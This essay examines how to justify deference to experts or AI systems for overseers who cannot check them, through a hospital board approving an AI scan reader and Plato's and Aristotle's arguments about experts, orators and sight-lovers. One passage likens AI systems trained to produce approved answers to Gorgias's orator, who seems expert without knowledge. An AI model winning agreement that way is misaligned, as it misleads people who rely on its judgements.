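# Justifying deference to experts or AI systems to people who cannot check them

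## What it means to justify deference to someone who cannot check

To defer is to accept a judgement because of who or what made it, rather than because one has assessed the grounds for it. Patients defer to doctors, courts to forensic chemists, ministers to economists, and a growing number of people to AI systems. Philosophers have argued about the practice since Plato, who asked how someone without medical knowledge could tell a doctor from an impostor. Modern discussion spans the theory of testimony (when a person may believe what others tell her), political philosophy (when those who know more may decide for the rest), and recent work on AI systems whose outputs people use without being able to follow how the systems reached them. A person who lacks the expert's knowledge cannot follow the expert's own reasons, so anyone who wants her to defer must offer her reasons of another kind. A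 question common to all three fields is whether those reasons must start from things she already believes.

### The hospital board

Suppose a hospital's managers want an AI system to read chest scans and mark each one as clear or suspicious. The treating doctors will act on the mark without waiting for a radiologist to read the scan. The hospital's board has to approve the plan. Its members are an accountant, a lawyer, a retired head teacher and some local business owners, and none of them can read a scan. The head of radiology comes to the board meeting to ask for their votes.

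The case is invented but close to real practice. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip 2026), a law firm's guide for hospital directors, lists reading medical images among the jobs that AI already does in the province. It proposes that the chief executive approve diagnostic systems while the board sets the policy and monitors the results. Whether board members vote on a system or monitor it, they cannot read the scans themselves. They are therefore overseers, meaning people who must approve, supervise or live under a judgement that they lack the expertise to check. Patients are overseers too, because they live under the judgement.

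The head of radiology could show the board a scan and point to a pale patch on the left lung. The patch is a first-order reason, one that bears directly on whether the judgement is correct. It is little help to the board members, who can see the patch but do not know whether patches like it matter. She could instead tell them how the system performed on old scans from patients whose later history the hospital knows. That is a second-order reason, a reason to trust the source of the judgement. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) distinguishes an expert's reasons R for a conclusion from a novice's reasons R* for believing that the expert has good reasons. The novice usually lacks R, because she does not have some of the premises, cannot judge how well they support the conclusion, and does not know what would count against it, but she may still have R*. An AI system may have nothing that resembles a doctor's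 reasons, so in its case R* is a set of reasons for thinking that its outputs tend to be right.

A board member who relied on a second-order reason, such as a long and honest track record, would do much better than one who tried to judge the patch by looking at it. Some trustees want only second-order reasons. In the American Hospital Association's podcast *How Boards Should Engage in AI Decision-Making*, the hospital board vice chair Ajay Gupta says that whether AI systems really reason "honestly doesn't matter" to a board, which needs to know what they can do for the hospital. Gupta also runs a health-care AI company, which is itself a second-order consideration in weighing his view.

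### The argument in standard form

Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the argument from expert opinion three premises: E is an expert in domain D, E asserts that A is true, and A lies within D. The conclusion is that one may plausibly take A to be true. With "reliable source" in place of "expert", the case before the board looks like this:

1. The source is reliable in this field.
2. This question lies in the field.
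3. The source reports what it finds.
4. So, accept the report.

The change of word avoids a dispute over what counts as an epistemic authority. Some philosophers hold that an authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them, while others require only that it be better placed to supply knowledge. Lange (2025) takes the second view in *Epistemic Deference to AI* and concludes that some AI systems qualify. The board does not need to settle the dispute, since it wants to know whether the system gets scans right.

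The conclusion is defeasible, meaning it stands only until someone produces a good enough reason against it. Walton attaches six critical questions to the argument, including whether other experts agree and whether the opinion rests on evidence. Who bears the burden of proof depends on the question. If a board member asks what evidence supports the reports, the head of radiology has to produce some or the argument fails. But a board member who suggests that the source is untrustworthy has to support the charge.

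Premise 3 is the easiest to establish, since anyone can read the word "clear" on a form. But the board will never see the forms. It is approving thousands of future arguments with this structure, each with its own third premise, so its decision depends on whether it can support the other two premises from what it already believes.

Premise 2 is easy to establish for typical cases and harder for unusual ones. An ordinary chest scan of an ordinary adult plainly falls within the domain of reading chest scans. But the developers may have tested the system only on adults when the hospital also treats children, or the hospital may buy a different scanner next year. For Lange, one condition for withholding deference is that the question falls outside the system's validated domain, but a layperson will often not notice when it does.

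Premise 1 is the hardest to justify, because no member has any grounds in radiology for calling the system reliable. But members do have more ordinary beliefs that could support it. They believe that a source with a good record on cases where the truth came out later will probably go on being right, that a test by an outsider counts for more than a test by the seller, and that the head of radiology has never misled them. The last belief introduces a second argument of the same form, with the head of radiology as the source and the quality of AI systems as the field, though it is fair to ask whether she is an expert in that field. One deference argument can depend on another in this way, but the chain has to end in something that the board believes without an expert's help.

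The argument also has an unstated premise, the step from "a reliable source reports it" to "accept it". Walton discusses a critic, Moti Mizrahi, who rejects the corresponding step for experts because he holds that they do only slightly better than chance. Walton replies that Mizrahi treats the step as a strict or statistical law, when it is a rule of thumb that yields to contrary evidence. This reply seems incomplete, because a rule of thumb is also useless if the experts are mostly wrong. Writing "reliable" into premise 1 answers the objection better, because Mizrahi's doubt then becomes a doubt about whether this particular source meets the premise, which is what the board should ask.

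Company law already uses arguments of this kind. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects a director who relies in good faith on someone's opinion if she reasonably believes that the matter lies within that person's competence and if the corporation chose the person with reasonable care. It does not require her to check the opinion. The condition about competence matches premise 2, and care in the choice is a rough stand-in for premise 1. Ontario law requires somewhat more. Watts and colleagues explain that directors there can plead reliance on professional reports only if they understand the matter well enough to supervise it, and that they keep a duty to ask informed questions. But the board need not understand a system's technical architecture. For systems that change after installation, it must satisfy itself that management controls the changes, keeps logs and requires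 human approval, all of which an accountant can examine.

### Three readings of the acceptance constraint

The head of radiology has to start from some premises. The acceptance constraint is the demand that a justification for deference start from premises the overseer already accepts. Plato's *Meno* contains an early, related demand, which the scholar Gail Fine named the dialectical requirement. People who invoke the acceptance constraint on the board's behalf could mean quite different things by it.

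People who say that a justification must start from premises its audience accepts may be giving practical advice about persuasion, on the grounds that other premises will not work. If the head of radiology opens with a claim about neural networks that nobody in the room believes, she will lose the vote. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund finds the same ambiguity in John Stuart Mill, who wanted educated citizens to have extra votes, but only on grounds that the others could understand and see to be just. Estlund notes that Mill may have meant this as a moral demand, or may only have shared Aristotle's practical worry that an arrangement without such grounds will have "many enemies". As a universal claim about what persuades people, the practical reading is surely false, since boards have approved many proposals out of fatigue rather than because they accepted the premises.

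On the epistemic reading, the board member's belief that the reports are right is unjustified unless she has grounds of her own for it. The head of radiology may have excellent grounds, but they don't help a listener who cannot access them. Goldman writes that a hearer choosing between rival speakers "can only appeal to his own justificational resources". Tyler Burge, however, has defended an Acceptance Principle, on which a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true, provided she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to accept it. If Burge is right, the board may start by believing the head of radiology without prior evidence that the head is reliable.

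Goldman does not try to refute Burge's principle, but argues that it settles less than it seems to. If you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut while a stranger calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle, you may perhaps be entitled to believe him. If you then open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold, you lose that entitlement because you now have evidence about the source. When two experts contradict each other, the default entitlement does not help, because it favours both. A board is in much the same position even when it hears from only one expert, since its job is to raise the doubts that suspend the default. Burge's principle may excuse a patient who believes her doctor, but it is a poor defence for an overseer who never asked any questions.

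The political reading is about power rather than belief, and holds that exercising power over someone is illegitimate without reasons that she can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* states that a coercive law is justified in a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. Its *Public Reason* entry places such views between two simpler standards, consent and truth. A correct judgement is not enough, but actual consent is not required. Estlund's version, qualified acceptability, disqualifies some objections. In the hospital, the reading applies chiefly to patients, over whom the board has power, and with less force where they can easily go elsewhere. If the hospital is the only one within reach, a decision about who reads the scans is closer to a coercive law.

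### How the readings come apart

Suppose every member of the board believes that computers do not make mistakes. The head of radiology tells them that the system is a computer, and the vote is unanimous. This satisfies the practical reading, because she started from a premise the members accept and it persuaded them, yet no member has a justified belief about the scans. Some people do trust AI in a similar way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a study in which Kapania and colleagues found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes.

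In the reverse case, an outside body with no stake in the sale has tested the system on the hospital's own past scans. The board members have the results and every reason to trust the testers. They therefore have grounds to accept the conclusion, but they vote no because the hospital's last computer project, a billing system, lost a year of invoices.

The political reading can fail while both of the others are satisfied. Suppose the board votes yes for a good reason, its twenty years of dealing with a scrupulous head of radiology. That experience justifies the members' belief and moved them to vote, but patients who don't share it may have no access to that reason and no cause to accept it. The board's power can also be legitimate while its belief is unjustified. Patients might all have sufficient reason to endorse a rule that lets an elected board decide such things and gives patients a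 right to ask for a human reading, and the board might then decide carelessly.

### What counts as accepting a premise

"Already accepts" is also unclear about whether a board member believes a premise, would accept it once she thought it over, or can merely understand it. The accountant believes that the head of radiology is honest. She has never considered whether a seller's test of its own product deserves a discount, but she would agree at once that it does, because she would never let a company audit itself. She can understand the sentence "this system misses fewer tumours than our radiologists do" without having any idea whether it is true.

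That last sentence is close to premise 1, which is the claim in dispute. If a justification could start from anything the board understands, the head of radiology could simply assert that the system is reliable. Requiring only that the board understand the premises is therefore too weak a constraint. Mill asked that people see the justice of the grounds as well as understand them.

Actual acceptance has the advantage that we can check it by asking people. Carneades, a software model of argument that Walton describes, relies on it. The audience decides which starting premises are accepted, and the program calculates whether the conclusion follows. That standard is right for persuasion, but as a test of legitimacy it is both too permissive and too strict. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* warned that it risks approving regimes that rest mainly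 on bad reasons. It would also let one stubborn member of the audience defeat any argument by refusing to believe its first premise.

Most theorists of public justification therefore use some form of acceptance on reflection. They idealise, meaning they imagine the person with better information and reasoning and ask what she would then endorse. This method has a limit specific to deference, which is that the improvement must stop short of the expertise in question. With enough extra information, the accountant would become a radiologist, who could judge the system's reports by looking at the scans. She would then have first-order reasons and no need to defer, so what she accepted would reveal very little about what the real accountant can reasonably rely on tonight. The improvement can still remove muddle and inconsistency and remind her of what she knows about audits.

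### Giving a reason and causing agreement

A person can have a reason that nobody has given her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, public justification does not require anyone to present the reasons. People can also agree without having a reason. The head of radiology might win the board's vote with a polished demonstration, or by putting the item last on a long agenda, but that would not give the members a reason to agree. To do that, she has to offer something relevant to whether the reports are right or the source is reliable, and the members must be able to see that it is relevant. A rough test is whether the same presentation would have persuaded them just as much if the system had been bad.

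The line is hard to draw when what is displayed looks like reasoning. Many AI systems show a chain of thought, a text that sets out steps towards the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that these displays lead people to attribute human-like understanding and superior knowledge to a system, and so to defer to it. A board member who reads such a text about a scan cannot assess the steps, so they do not give her the first-order reasons that they appear to contain. They might still serve as second-order evidence if good-looking steps tended to accompany correct answers. Goldman similarly allows a novice to infer expertise from how consistently one debater answers the other's objections, but he is wary of this cue even among humans, because a well-coached witness can also be fluent. Until someone shows the board that good-looking steps and accuracy go together,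 the text may impress its members but does not justify deference.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites experiments by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. The board cannot engage with the reasoning about a scan, so it can only scrutinize the source of the recommendation.

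## Plato's argument to people who deny that they lack knowledge

The members of the hospital board know that they cannot read a chest scan. People who think they know as much as anyone, and who will be angry to hear otherwise, are harder to persuade. Plato wrote an argument for them in the *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which Socrates describes an ideally just city. Socrates wants philosophers to rule because he thinks only they have knowledge, and he looks for a way to show this to people who reject his theory of knowledge.

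### The audience

Socrates tells Glaucon, one of his two main partners in the conversation, that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy seriously. He has put off saying this because he expects ridicule. Glaucon warns that a crowd of respectable men will throw off their cloaks, grab the nearest weapon and attack him. Socrates decides that his best defence is to define what he means by a philosopher.

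Socrates begins by saying that a philosopher loves all wisdom, as a wine lover welcomes every wine. Glaucon points out that this definition would include some odd people, such as theatre enthusiasts, who delight in learning things and go to every festival of Dionysus in town and country but would never sit through a serious discussion. Scholars call these enthusiasts the sight-lovers.

To exclude the sight-lovers, Socrates turns to his theory of Forms. Gail Fine, in *Knowledge and belief in Republic V-VII* (1990), explains a Form as a property such as beauty, distinct from beautiful objects like the Parthenon and from visible features like bright colour. The sight-lovers enjoy beautiful sounds and colours but do not believe in beauty itself. Socrates compares them to dreamers, who mistake a likeness for the thing it resembles. He says they have only belief, while a person who grasps beauty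 itself has knowledge. Glaucon, who already accepts Forms, agrees at every step, but Socrates had remarked beforehand that the point would be hard to explain to anyone else.

Socrates starts again by asking what they should do if the man they have just described gets angry and says that it isn't true. He suggests that they soothe him and win him over gently, "without telling him too plainly that he is not in his right mind". No sight-lover is in the room, and Glaucon answers on his behalf. This arrangement has a weakness, because Glaucon already believes the conclusion and has offered to help by giving more suitable answers than another man might. We learn what a sight-lover would say only if Glaucon has guessed correctly.

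### The rule in the *Meno*

The rule that Fine applies to this conversation comes from Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates says that an answer to a friend should be true and should also "make use of those points which the questioned person acknowledges he knows" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates has defined shape as the one thing that always accompanies colour. Meno calls this silly and asks what Socrates would say to someone who did not know what colour was. Socrates replies that his answer was true, and that he would tell a quarrelsome debater to refute it if he could. But he thinks friends should be answered more mildly, so he drops colour and asks whether Meno recognises such a thing as an end or limit. Meno does, and Socrates can continue from there.

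Fine turns the remark into the dialectical requirement that an argument should use only claims that the interlocutor accepts and that are either true or believed by the speaker to be true. This rules out the premise that computers never make mistakes, which a hospital board might accept, because it is false. It also rules out a correct account of why a pale patch on a lung matters, because the board has no view on the subject and so doesn't already accept the account.

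In Benjamin Jowett's translation of the *Meno*, the premises need only be ones that the other person "would be willing to admit". Lamb's is stricter and requires the person to acknowledge that he knows them. Jowett's wording fits the *Republic* better, because a theatre-goer has probably never considered whether knowledge is always of what is, but would say yes if asked.

Socrates presents the rule as good manners between friends, in a conversation about shapes where nobody stands to gain power. He does not repeat it when he turns to the sight-lovers, but Fine infers that it still applies because he plans to persuade them gently. The inference seems fair, since Glaucon has just accepted an argument from Forms that Socrates thinks would fail with anyone else. On Fine's view, Socrates' opening premises should not mention Forms or contain anything the sight-lovers would readily dispute or find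 unfamiliar, though his conclusions may be as controversial as he likes.

### The argument step by step

Diener (2007), in *An Argument Against Sight-Lovers*, sets out the passage in twenty-one steps. A shorter version runs as follows:

1. Someone who knows, knows something, and what he knows is. Nobody can know what is not.
2. If anything both is and is not, it lies between what fully is and what in no way is. Whatever state of mind deals with it lies between knowledge and ignorance.
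3. Knowledge and belief are different powers, as sight and hearing are, because knowledge is infallible and belief is not.
4. Different powers deal with different things, so belief does not deal with what is.
5. Belief does not deal with what is not either, because a person who believes always believes something.
6. Belief is darker than knowledge and brighter than ignorance. It therefore lies between them and deals with what both is and is not.
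7. Each of the many beautiful things will also appear ugly in some way, each just thing unjust, and each double also a half. Such things both are and are not.
8. So people who look only at the many beautiful things have beliefs about them and no knowledge, while people who contemplate beauty itself have knowledge.

Most of this argument is easy to accept, and the sight-lover may already believe step 7. Panayides (2025) argues in *The Sight-Lovers of Republic V and Plato's Critique of their Ontology* that the sight-lovers take everyday objects to be bundles of things such as colours and shapes. Someone with this view will look for a painting's beauty in its colours, and will have seen the same colours look ugly in other things.

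Step 4 is much less obvious. Fine points out that husbandry and butchery do different work on the same animals, so two powers can differ and still deal with the same things. A sight-lover might add that on the morning of the festival he believed his favourite chorus would win, and by evening he knew it had. The same fact seems to have been the object first of his belief and then of his knowledge. Whether he should resist the step depends on what Socrates means by "is".

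### Three meanings of "is"

The Greek verb for "to be" can mean that something exists (the existential sense), that it has some feature (the predicative sense), or that it is true (the veridical sense). Fine reads the claims about knowledge and belief in each sense and asks which version a sight-lover would accept at the start.

| Sense of "is" | Knowledge is of | Belief is of | Fine's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
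| Exists | what exists | what half-exists | Sight-lovers have no reason to grant that anything half-exists |
| Has a feature | what is, say, beautiful | what is both beautiful and not beautiful | A person can surely know that a pencil is equal to one thing and unequal to another |
| Is true | true propositions | propositions, some true and some false | Sight-lovers can accept this, since it says only that knowledge entails truth |

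She chooses the truth-based sense, which also repairs step 4. People can know only true propositions but can believe false ones too, so the propositions they can know and those they can believe form different sets, even if every proposition in both is about the same painting. Knowledge and belief can therefore have different contents without having different objects, and the sight-lover can keep his account of the chorus.

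In step 7 the verb "are" changes its sense, because "the many beautiful things are and are not" has to mean that they are beautiful and not beautiful. Fine argues that Socrates makes the change deliberately. She takes the "many beautifuls" to be visible features such as bright colour. A sight-lover who has to say what beauty is, at least in a particular painting, names one of these features. But some brightly coloured things are ugly, so his definition is false. Plato says in the *Meno* that knowledge requires a correct account of the thing known, so the sight-lover has no knowledge of beauty. He still has some true beliefs about it, because many brightly coloured things are beautiful and his definition will often lead him to them.

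The choice between these senses also affects the case for letting philosophers rule. On the traditional interpretation, knowledge is only of Forms and belief is only of things we see and touch. Philosophers would then have mere beliefs about which laws a city should pass, like everyone else, and Fine asks why that would qualify them to rule. On her reading, all knowledge requires knowledge of Forms, but it can also be about other things, so a philosopher can use what he knows of justice itself to work out which laws are just.

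### The replies to Fine

Diener defends the traditional interpretation against Fine while accepting her dialectical requirement, which Diener argues applies to the premises of an argument and not to what follows from them. The sight-lovers would certainly object to the idea that the things they love only half-exist, but Socrates derives it rather than asking them to grant it at the outset. Diener cites Francisco Gonzalez, who noted in 1996 that the first mention of something between being and not being is only conditional: if there is such a thing, then whatever deals with it lies between knowledge and ignorance. A sight-lover can agree to that and still think there is no such thing.

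Fine agrees that conclusions may be controversial, so she and Diener differ only over where the claim about belief belongs in the argument. Fine lists it among the opening premises, but in the text Socrates first introduces it with an "if" and does not settle what belief deals with until he has argued that belief is neither knowledge nor ignorance. Diener seems to be right on this point.

Diener is less convincing about step 4. He replies that Socrates states that knowledge and belief are different powers, and does not infer it from his account of what makes powers differ. But the doubtful inference comes next, from different powers to different objects. In Diener's outline, powers are the same if they deal with the same things and do the same work, and different if they deal with different things and do different work. Husbandry and butchery fit neither description, because they deal with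 the same animals but do different work. If "different things" means different objects, the sight-lover still has a premise he can reasonably reject.

Another objection to Fine draws on Michael Stokes, whom Diener quotes as arguing in 1992 that the context of the passage "deals with existence". The sight-lovers deny that there is any such thing as beauty itself. They have never denied that whatever people know is true, and if Socrates had wanted them to accept only that, he would not have needed to soothe anyone. This shows that the argument must establish the existence of Forms, but not that it must start from a premise about existence. Fine's version also concludes that Forms exist, and it follows the rule in the *Meno* by arguing from premises both sides accept to a conclusion they dispute.

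Step 5, where Socrates says that nobody can believe what is not, is a bigger problem for Fine's reading. If "what is not" means "what is false", then nobody can believe a falsehood, but on Fine's reading belief differs from knowledge precisely because beliefs can be false. Diener, drawing on Gonzalez, calls this a contradiction at the centre of the argument. A defender could take "what is not" to mean "nothing at all", but then "is" would change its meaning partway through the proof.

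None of these critics rejects the requirement itself. It is even compatible with the traditional view that knowledge and opinion have objects of different kinds. *The distinction between knowledge and opinion in Rep. 477c1-478a6* holds that Socrates proves this view from premises the sight-lovers would find self-evident. An argument with acceptable premises may still fail to persuade, however, and Kawashima (2018), in *Have sight-lovers been persuaded?*, observes that interpreters have seldom asked whether this one would have persuaded the sight-lovers.

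### What a sight-lover could still refuse

Fine herself supplies the best reasons for doubt. Socrates must assume that a single property makes all beautiful things beautiful to get from "your definition of beauty is false" to "you do not know what beauty is". Scholars call this assumption the One over Many. Fine concedes that it "might well be thought to violate" the dialectical requirement. Her concession is too weak, because the sight-lover, as Socrates describes him, cannot bear to hear anyone say that the beautiful is one.

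The refutation fails without the assumption that beauty is a single property. The sight-lover says that the beauty of one painting is its bright colour and the beauty of another is its sombre colour. Socrates shows him a garish and ugly cloak. If beauty is a single property, the cloak proves that bright colour is not beauty. But the sight-lover's claim about bright colour was only about the first painting, so he can agree that the cloak is ugly without taking anything back.

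Socrates might have tried to argue for the assumption. In the *Meno* he asks what is common to the round, the straight and everything else that Meno calls a figure, and he could have asked a sight-lover the same question about the many things he calls by one word. The sight-lover could answer that they have only the word in common. Socrates would then need a further argument, and the passage in the *Republic* does not contain one.

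Fine's second footnote discusses the principle that a person can know something about a thing only if he knows what the thing is. She says it "seems controversial", and most festival-goers would surely agree, since they would claim to know that last night's chorus sang beautifully even if they couldn't define beauty.

Her third doubt, raised in her main text, is that Socrates has to assume that knowledge is possible. Otherwise, the failure of every account in terms of visible features would not show that there must be something else to know. She writes that the sight-lovers might protest that if they lack knowledge, then so does everyone else.

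### What the argument would prove if it worked

If the sight-lover grants every step, including those he could refuse, he will believe that he has no knowledge of beauty or justice, and that anyone who contemplates beauty itself or justice itself does have knowledge. To accept the rule of philosophers, he would also have to believe that somebody has this knowledge, that the people asking for power are the ones who have it, and that it would make them govern well.

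The argument gives him almost no help with the first two points. Socrates tells Glaucon that few people could ever see beauty itself, but he does not point to one. He also cannot offer himself as a complete example because, as Fine notes, he says in the next book that he has only beliefs about the Form of the good, the highest object of a philosopher's study. The hospital board would be in the same position if the head of radiology proved that none of its members could read a scan. They would believe her but have no more reason than before to approve the system.

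If the sight-lover opposed philosophers because he thought he knew as much about justice as they did, accepting that he lacks knowledge removes that reason. But he still may not trust them. He may decide that when nobody knows, everybody should have a say, or that offices should be filled by lot, as many were in Athens.

The sight-lover has also gained a way to test anyone who claims to know what beauty is. Such a person should be able to give an account of beauty, and the sight-lover can look for something ugly that fits it. If he finds one, he has shown that the claimant doesn't know, without needing any expertise of his own. If he finds none, the claimant may know, or the sight-lover may not have looked hard enough. In the *Charmides*, Plato explores the wider puzzle of how someone without knowledge could recognise it in others.

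Socrates uses a comparison with sight to argue that those who have knowledge should rule. He asks Glaucon whether a guardian should be blind or sharp-sighted, then says that people without knowledge of the Forms are as good as blind, since they have no clear pattern to look to when they make or protect laws. Anyone would accept that a guard should be able to see, but the sight-lover has less reason to accept that knowing justice itself is like having good eyes, and the argument about belief and knowledge did not address that. Socrates adds that the philosophers must also match other people in experience and virtue. This requirement is sensible, but it gives the sight-lover two more things to check.

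Adeimantus, the other main partner in the conversation, then objects to Socrates' whole method. He says that nobody can refute Socrates, but his listeners come away unconvinced. They lack practice in question and answer, so they feel that each question leads them slightly astray and that the small slips add up to a large one. He compares them to weak draughts players whom an expert hems in until they have no move left, and says their silence does not show that Socrates is right.

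Suppose a listener is 95 per cent sure of each of twenty steps, all of which the conclusion needs, and that the chances of error are independent. The probability that every step is sound is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. She can therefore accept each premise and still reasonably doubt the conclusion. The rule in the *Meno* does not protect her, because it requires only that she accept each premise, however much doubt builds up along the way. Short arguments are safer for people in her position, and so are arguments whose conclusions they can check against something else they know.

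Adeimantus's listeners have noticed that most people who stay too long in philosophy turn into cranks, if not rascals, and that even the best of them become useless to their cities. This track record is a second-order reason against deferring to philosophers. Socrates admits that the observation is correct but blames the cities, comparing them to a ship whose crew has no use for a true navigator.

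Later in the conversation, Plato has Socrates ask whether the men with the weapons are now gentler. Adeimantus says they are much gentler, if they are reasonable, and that they will perhaps be less fierce at the thought of philosophers in power. Socrates then proposes to call them completely tamed and convinced, so that they may agree "for very shame, if for no other reason". Adeimantus consents, again on behalf of people who are not there. A man who agrees out of shame has not been given a reason, which is a poor result for an argument that was supposed to start from what he believed. Elsewhere in the dialogue, with the noble falsehood, Socrates is willing to give up the rule's requirement of truth as well.

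### Aristotle on audiences that cannot follow the expert

Aristotle, Plato's student, made the same demand in his teaching on argument. The first chapter of his *Topics* distinguishes demonstration, which reasons from premises that are true and primary, from dialectic, which reasons from generally accepted opinions. The second chapter lists the uses of dialectic, one of which is in casual encounters. Once we have collected the opinions that most people hold, we can meet them on the ground "not of other people's convictions but of their own", and we can redirect any argument that they seem to state badly. The speaker starts from his listeners' beliefs but may try to change them.

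Aristotle thinks that experts, as well as laypeople, need arguments from generally held opinions. Experts need them to discuss the first principles of a science, which nobody can defend by appeal to that science because nothing in it comes before those principles.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a more practical reason. Aristotle writes that even the most exact knowledge will not easily convince some audiences, because argument from knowledge implies instruction and "there are people whom one cannot instruct". The speaker must instead use notions that everybody has. Aristotle does not say whether such people lack the ability, the patience or the time. The hospital board lacks the time, because radiology takes years to learn and cannot be taught in an evening meeting.

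Aristotle keeps the demand for truth but places it on the speaker. He says an orator should be able to argue both sides of a question, to see the facts clearly and answer unfair opponents, but must not make people believe what is wrong. He also condemns speakers who arouse a judge's anger or pity, which he compares to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He is more hopeful than Adeimantus about the outcome because he thinks people have a natural instinct for truth and usually arrive at it.

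That confidence depends on the subject. Aristotle says at the start of the *Rhetoric* that rhetoric and dialectic deal with matters that are more or less within everyone's knowledge and belief and belong to no particular science. His orator uses common notions to argue for the conclusion itself, for example that a defendant did what his accuser says. Nobody can argue this way that a pale patch on a lung is a tumour, because no widely shared opinion bears on it. But the question of whether a company may audit itself belongs to no science, so the accountant can reason about it as well as any radiologist.

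## Winning agreement without sharing the real reasons

Aristotle's orator relies on listeners whose own notions are enough to reach the conclusion. Suppose instead that a speaker's conclusion depends on ten true premises, and her listeners accept only three. The dialectical requirement lets her use only those three, so even if she is right, she cannot make her case while following that rule.

She may lose the vote. If she wants to win, she can teach her listeners until they accept the other seven premises, or argue from claims that they believe and she does not. She can also mislead them, or go ahead without their agreement. Plato explored all of these options, often with a doctor as the expert and a patient who dislikes the treatment. References such as 456b use the page numbers of a 1578 edition of his works.

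### The doctor and the orator

In Plato's *Gorgias* (456b), Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, boasts that he has often visited the sick with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded patients to take medicine or have surgery when the doctor could not. He says that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly to be chosen as physician, the orator would win. Socrates points out that the orator would win only before a crowd of people who know no medicine. By 459c Socrates has concluded that the orator needs no medical knowledge himself, only a way of seeming to know more than those who have it, which Gorgias considers a great convenience.

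In the first story rhetoric does some good, because a doctor has chosen the treatment. In the second, the city gets a physician who knows no medicine. The speeches might be equally persuasive, and a listener could not tell from the speech alone which situation he was in. The same worry arises about AI systems trained to produce answers that people approve of. The orator can easily satisfy the acceptance constraint, since he can choose his premises because they are popular.

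The doctor could try to teach the assembly some medicine, but Socrates says at 455a that nobody could instruct so many people in such important matters in a short time. Later in the dialogue, at 521e, Socrates imagines the doctor on trial before a jury of children, with a cook as prosecutor. The cook tells the children that the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while the cook has always given them treats. The doctor's only true reply is "All this I did, my boys, for your health", and Socrates expects the children to shout him down. Socrates expects to fare no better himself in an Athenian court, and Plato's first readers knew that one had condemned him to death.

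The children may want to be healthy, but they don't accept that bitter drinks will make them so. Shaw (2011), in *Socrates and the True Political Craft*, observes that the jury would presumably also convict a quack whose treatments hurt just as much, because it judges by the pain and cannot tell a doctor from a quack. No one can therefore learn from the verdict whether the doctor is any good. The comparison also makes the children look less foolish, since some people who hurt you and say it is for your own good are quacks.

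The doctor needs a second-order reason that children can grasp, and Shaw's observation that health is more pleasant than illness could supply one. Given that fact, even a jury that cares only about pleasure should do better at judging experts than at judging bunglers. The doctor could call children who took the medicine last year and are now running about, but Socrates does not let him call witnesses.

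### The crew that denies there is anything to know

In the *Republic*, from 488a, Socrates describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than the crew but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of sailing. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate. They drug the owner, take over the ship and feast on its stores, and they praise anyone who helps them get control as a navigator. A true navigator has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds. But in the translation in Antigone's *Navigating the Modern World* (2022), the sailors think there is "no such thing as an art of navigation" and regard a true navigator as a useless stargazer.

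Most second-order reasons for deferring to a navigator assume that navigation is a skill, which the sailors deny. A navigator's certificate, or praise from other navigators, is no evidence to someone who thinks there is no such skill. A record of safe arrivals might still impress the sailors, because they can recognise a harbour without believing that finding one takes skill. But they would have to let him steer before he could build that record on their ship.

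Plato's navigator does not try to win the sailors' agreement. Socrates says in the Republic (489b) that it is unnatural for a navigator to beg sailors to let him command them, and that a sick man should go to the doctor's door. On this view, the people who need an expert must seek him out. That seems reasonable to ask of a sick man, who knows that he is ill and that doctors exist. But the sailors don't know they need a navigator, so they have no reason to look for one.

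Sharples (1994), in *Plato on Democracy and Expertise*, reports Renford Bambrough's objection that Plato's comparisons of ruling with navigation and medicine beg the question, because they assume that experts can settle political questions as they settle questions in those crafts. A navigator knows how to reach Egypt, but his skill does not help him decide whether the ship should go there. If ruling a city mostly means choosing its goals, a citizen can reasonably reject the premise that there is an art of ruling, and the comparison with a ship will not persuade him.

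### The doctor who explains

Plato treats teaching more hopefully in the *Laws*, where a visitor from Athens discusses legislation with a Cretan and a Spartan. At 720 the Athenian contrasts two kinds of doctor. Slaves usually get a doctor who is himself a slave. He doesn't explain the illness or ask the patient to describe it, prescribes from experience with "the assurance of an autocrat", and hurries off to the next patient. The doctor who treats free men investigates the illness from its beginning. He talks to the patient and the patient's friends, learns from them, teaches them as much as he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents.

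The Athenian wants lawgivers to copy the second doctor, and at 721 he drafts a marriage law in two versions. The short one orders men to marry between the ages of thirty and thirty-five or pay a fine and lose certain honours. The long one adds that nature has given everyone a keen desire for immortality, and that human beings share in it by leaving children's children behind them. Megillus comes from a city that prefers brevity, but he chooses the long version. At 722 and 723 the Athenian compares the added part to a musical prelude and says that lawgivers have so far used only force, when they could have combined it with persuasion.

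The prelude starts from a wish that most bachelors probably have, not to lie in a nameless grave, so it partly meets the acceptance constraint. But unlike the free doctor, the lawgiver does not wait for consent, and a bachelor who finds the prelude unconvincing still pays the fine at thirty-five. The Athenian also says at 718d that he will be content if his words make the hearer "a little more docile, because a little less hostile", which falls well short of understanding. Sharples describes the preludes as explanation meant to win people over, but denies that this amounts to democracy, because Plato sees no value in consulting the citizens for its own sake.

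The prelude may not contain the lawgiver's main reason either. The Athenian begins with marriage because having children starts there in every state, and that concerns a lawgiver. In the prelude, he appeals to the bachelor's hope of being remembered. He may well believe both reasons, but the prelude would give a citizen only part of the answer to why the city fines bachelors.

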